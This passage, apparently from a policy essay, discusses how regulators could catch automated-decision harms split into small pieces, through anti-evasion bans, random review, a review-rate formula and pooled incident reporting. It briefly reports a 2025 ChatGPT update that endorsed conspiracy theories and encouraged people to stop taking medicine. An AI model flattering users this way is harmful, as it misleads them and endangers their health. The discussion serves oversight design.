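A general ban can cover gaps that precise rules leave. The American ban on splitting deposits covers the three $9,000 deposits that escape the one-day rule, but only if prosecutors prove that the customer meant to avoid a report. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms, relies less on motive. It bans companies from splitting a service to stay under its size thresholds, a provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 13 Anti-circumvention*. The European Commission can demand information when it suspects a split, and can still apply the Act to a company that has split its service in this way.

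A regulator of automated decisions could treat split programmes as one because of their combined effect, as the European Court of Justice reasoned about Ireland's thresholds. It could require proof of intent only for fines. Part of the burden would fall on honest organisations, which may separate their programmes for good reasons, such as privacy, and could not be sure how the regulator would see it. If the rule depended on motive instead, a dishonest organisation could write down a respectable reason before splitting its programme.

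Random review is harder to evade by splitting. If an office checks 50 of its 50,000 daily cases, each payment has a one in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. The company that split £10 million into 10,000 payments could expect ten to be reviewed, whether it made them in a week or over 200 days. The chance that none would be reviewed is about one in 22,000. The reviewers would also need to see the company's other invoices, because each £1,000 invoice looks harmless alone.

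*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for how much to review, assuming that unreviewed errors spread through later actions. If *c* is the cost of a review, *e* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* how strongly errors spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *e*) / (2*βe*). This applies when *e* is less than *c* and the answer is below 100%. With *β* at 1.5 and *e* at three-tenths of *c*, that share is 78%. The paper describes this harm as a third of the review cost, which would give 67%. A small change in an uncertain input therefore moves the answer by 11 points, and the value of *β* is only an illustration. The formula still supports reviewing some actions when the expected harm from each is less than the cost of reviewing it.

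An organisation can defeat random review by choosing the sample itself or by taking more care with cases it knows will be checked. An outsider should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final. Random review can still miss rare errors. If one decision in 100,000 is catastrophically wrong, 12,500 checks a year have only about a 12% chance of finding such an error.

### Adding up several organisations

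A single deployer can operate most of these rules alone, but it cannot see its competitors' decisions. The designs differ in what they cost and in who could combine the data:

| Design | Main cost | Data needed | Who could combine deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking rule | Disputes over what belongs together | Owners, dates and purposes | A regulator with access to company registers |
| Running total | Delays while a panel decides | Error rates and a price for each harm | The developer, if deployers must report to it |
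| Outcome trigger | False alarms | Checked cases, appeals or complaints | An ombudsman or sector regulator |
| Ban on evasion | Investigations and legal uncertainty | Internal plans and messages | A regulator that can demand documents |
| Random review | Reviewers' time | A full log of small decisions | An auditor that samples several deployers |

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people report bad experiences with a particular AI system to one body, which would look for patterns and act on them. The body could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government or charity. One of their examples is a loan algorithm that several banks use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began complaining on social media that it endorsed conspiracy theories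 and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. Few people would post about a £2 overcharge, so such problems need a formal reporting system. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the researchers knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

Two EU laws come close to counting related decisions together. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale, and people can complain to the authorities, but no number of complaints automatically forces a pause. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks every year, but each platform assesses only its own service.

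Neither law would help the drivers who paid a cent more per litre at petrol stations with different owners. A linking rule could combine those stations because they use similar software in the same town. Each owner's duties would then depend on what its competitors had bought, which it may not know and cannot control. Putting the duty on the software's supplier would be fairer, because the supplier knows which stations are its customers. If a town's stations used several suppliers, a regulator would still have to count those stations together.
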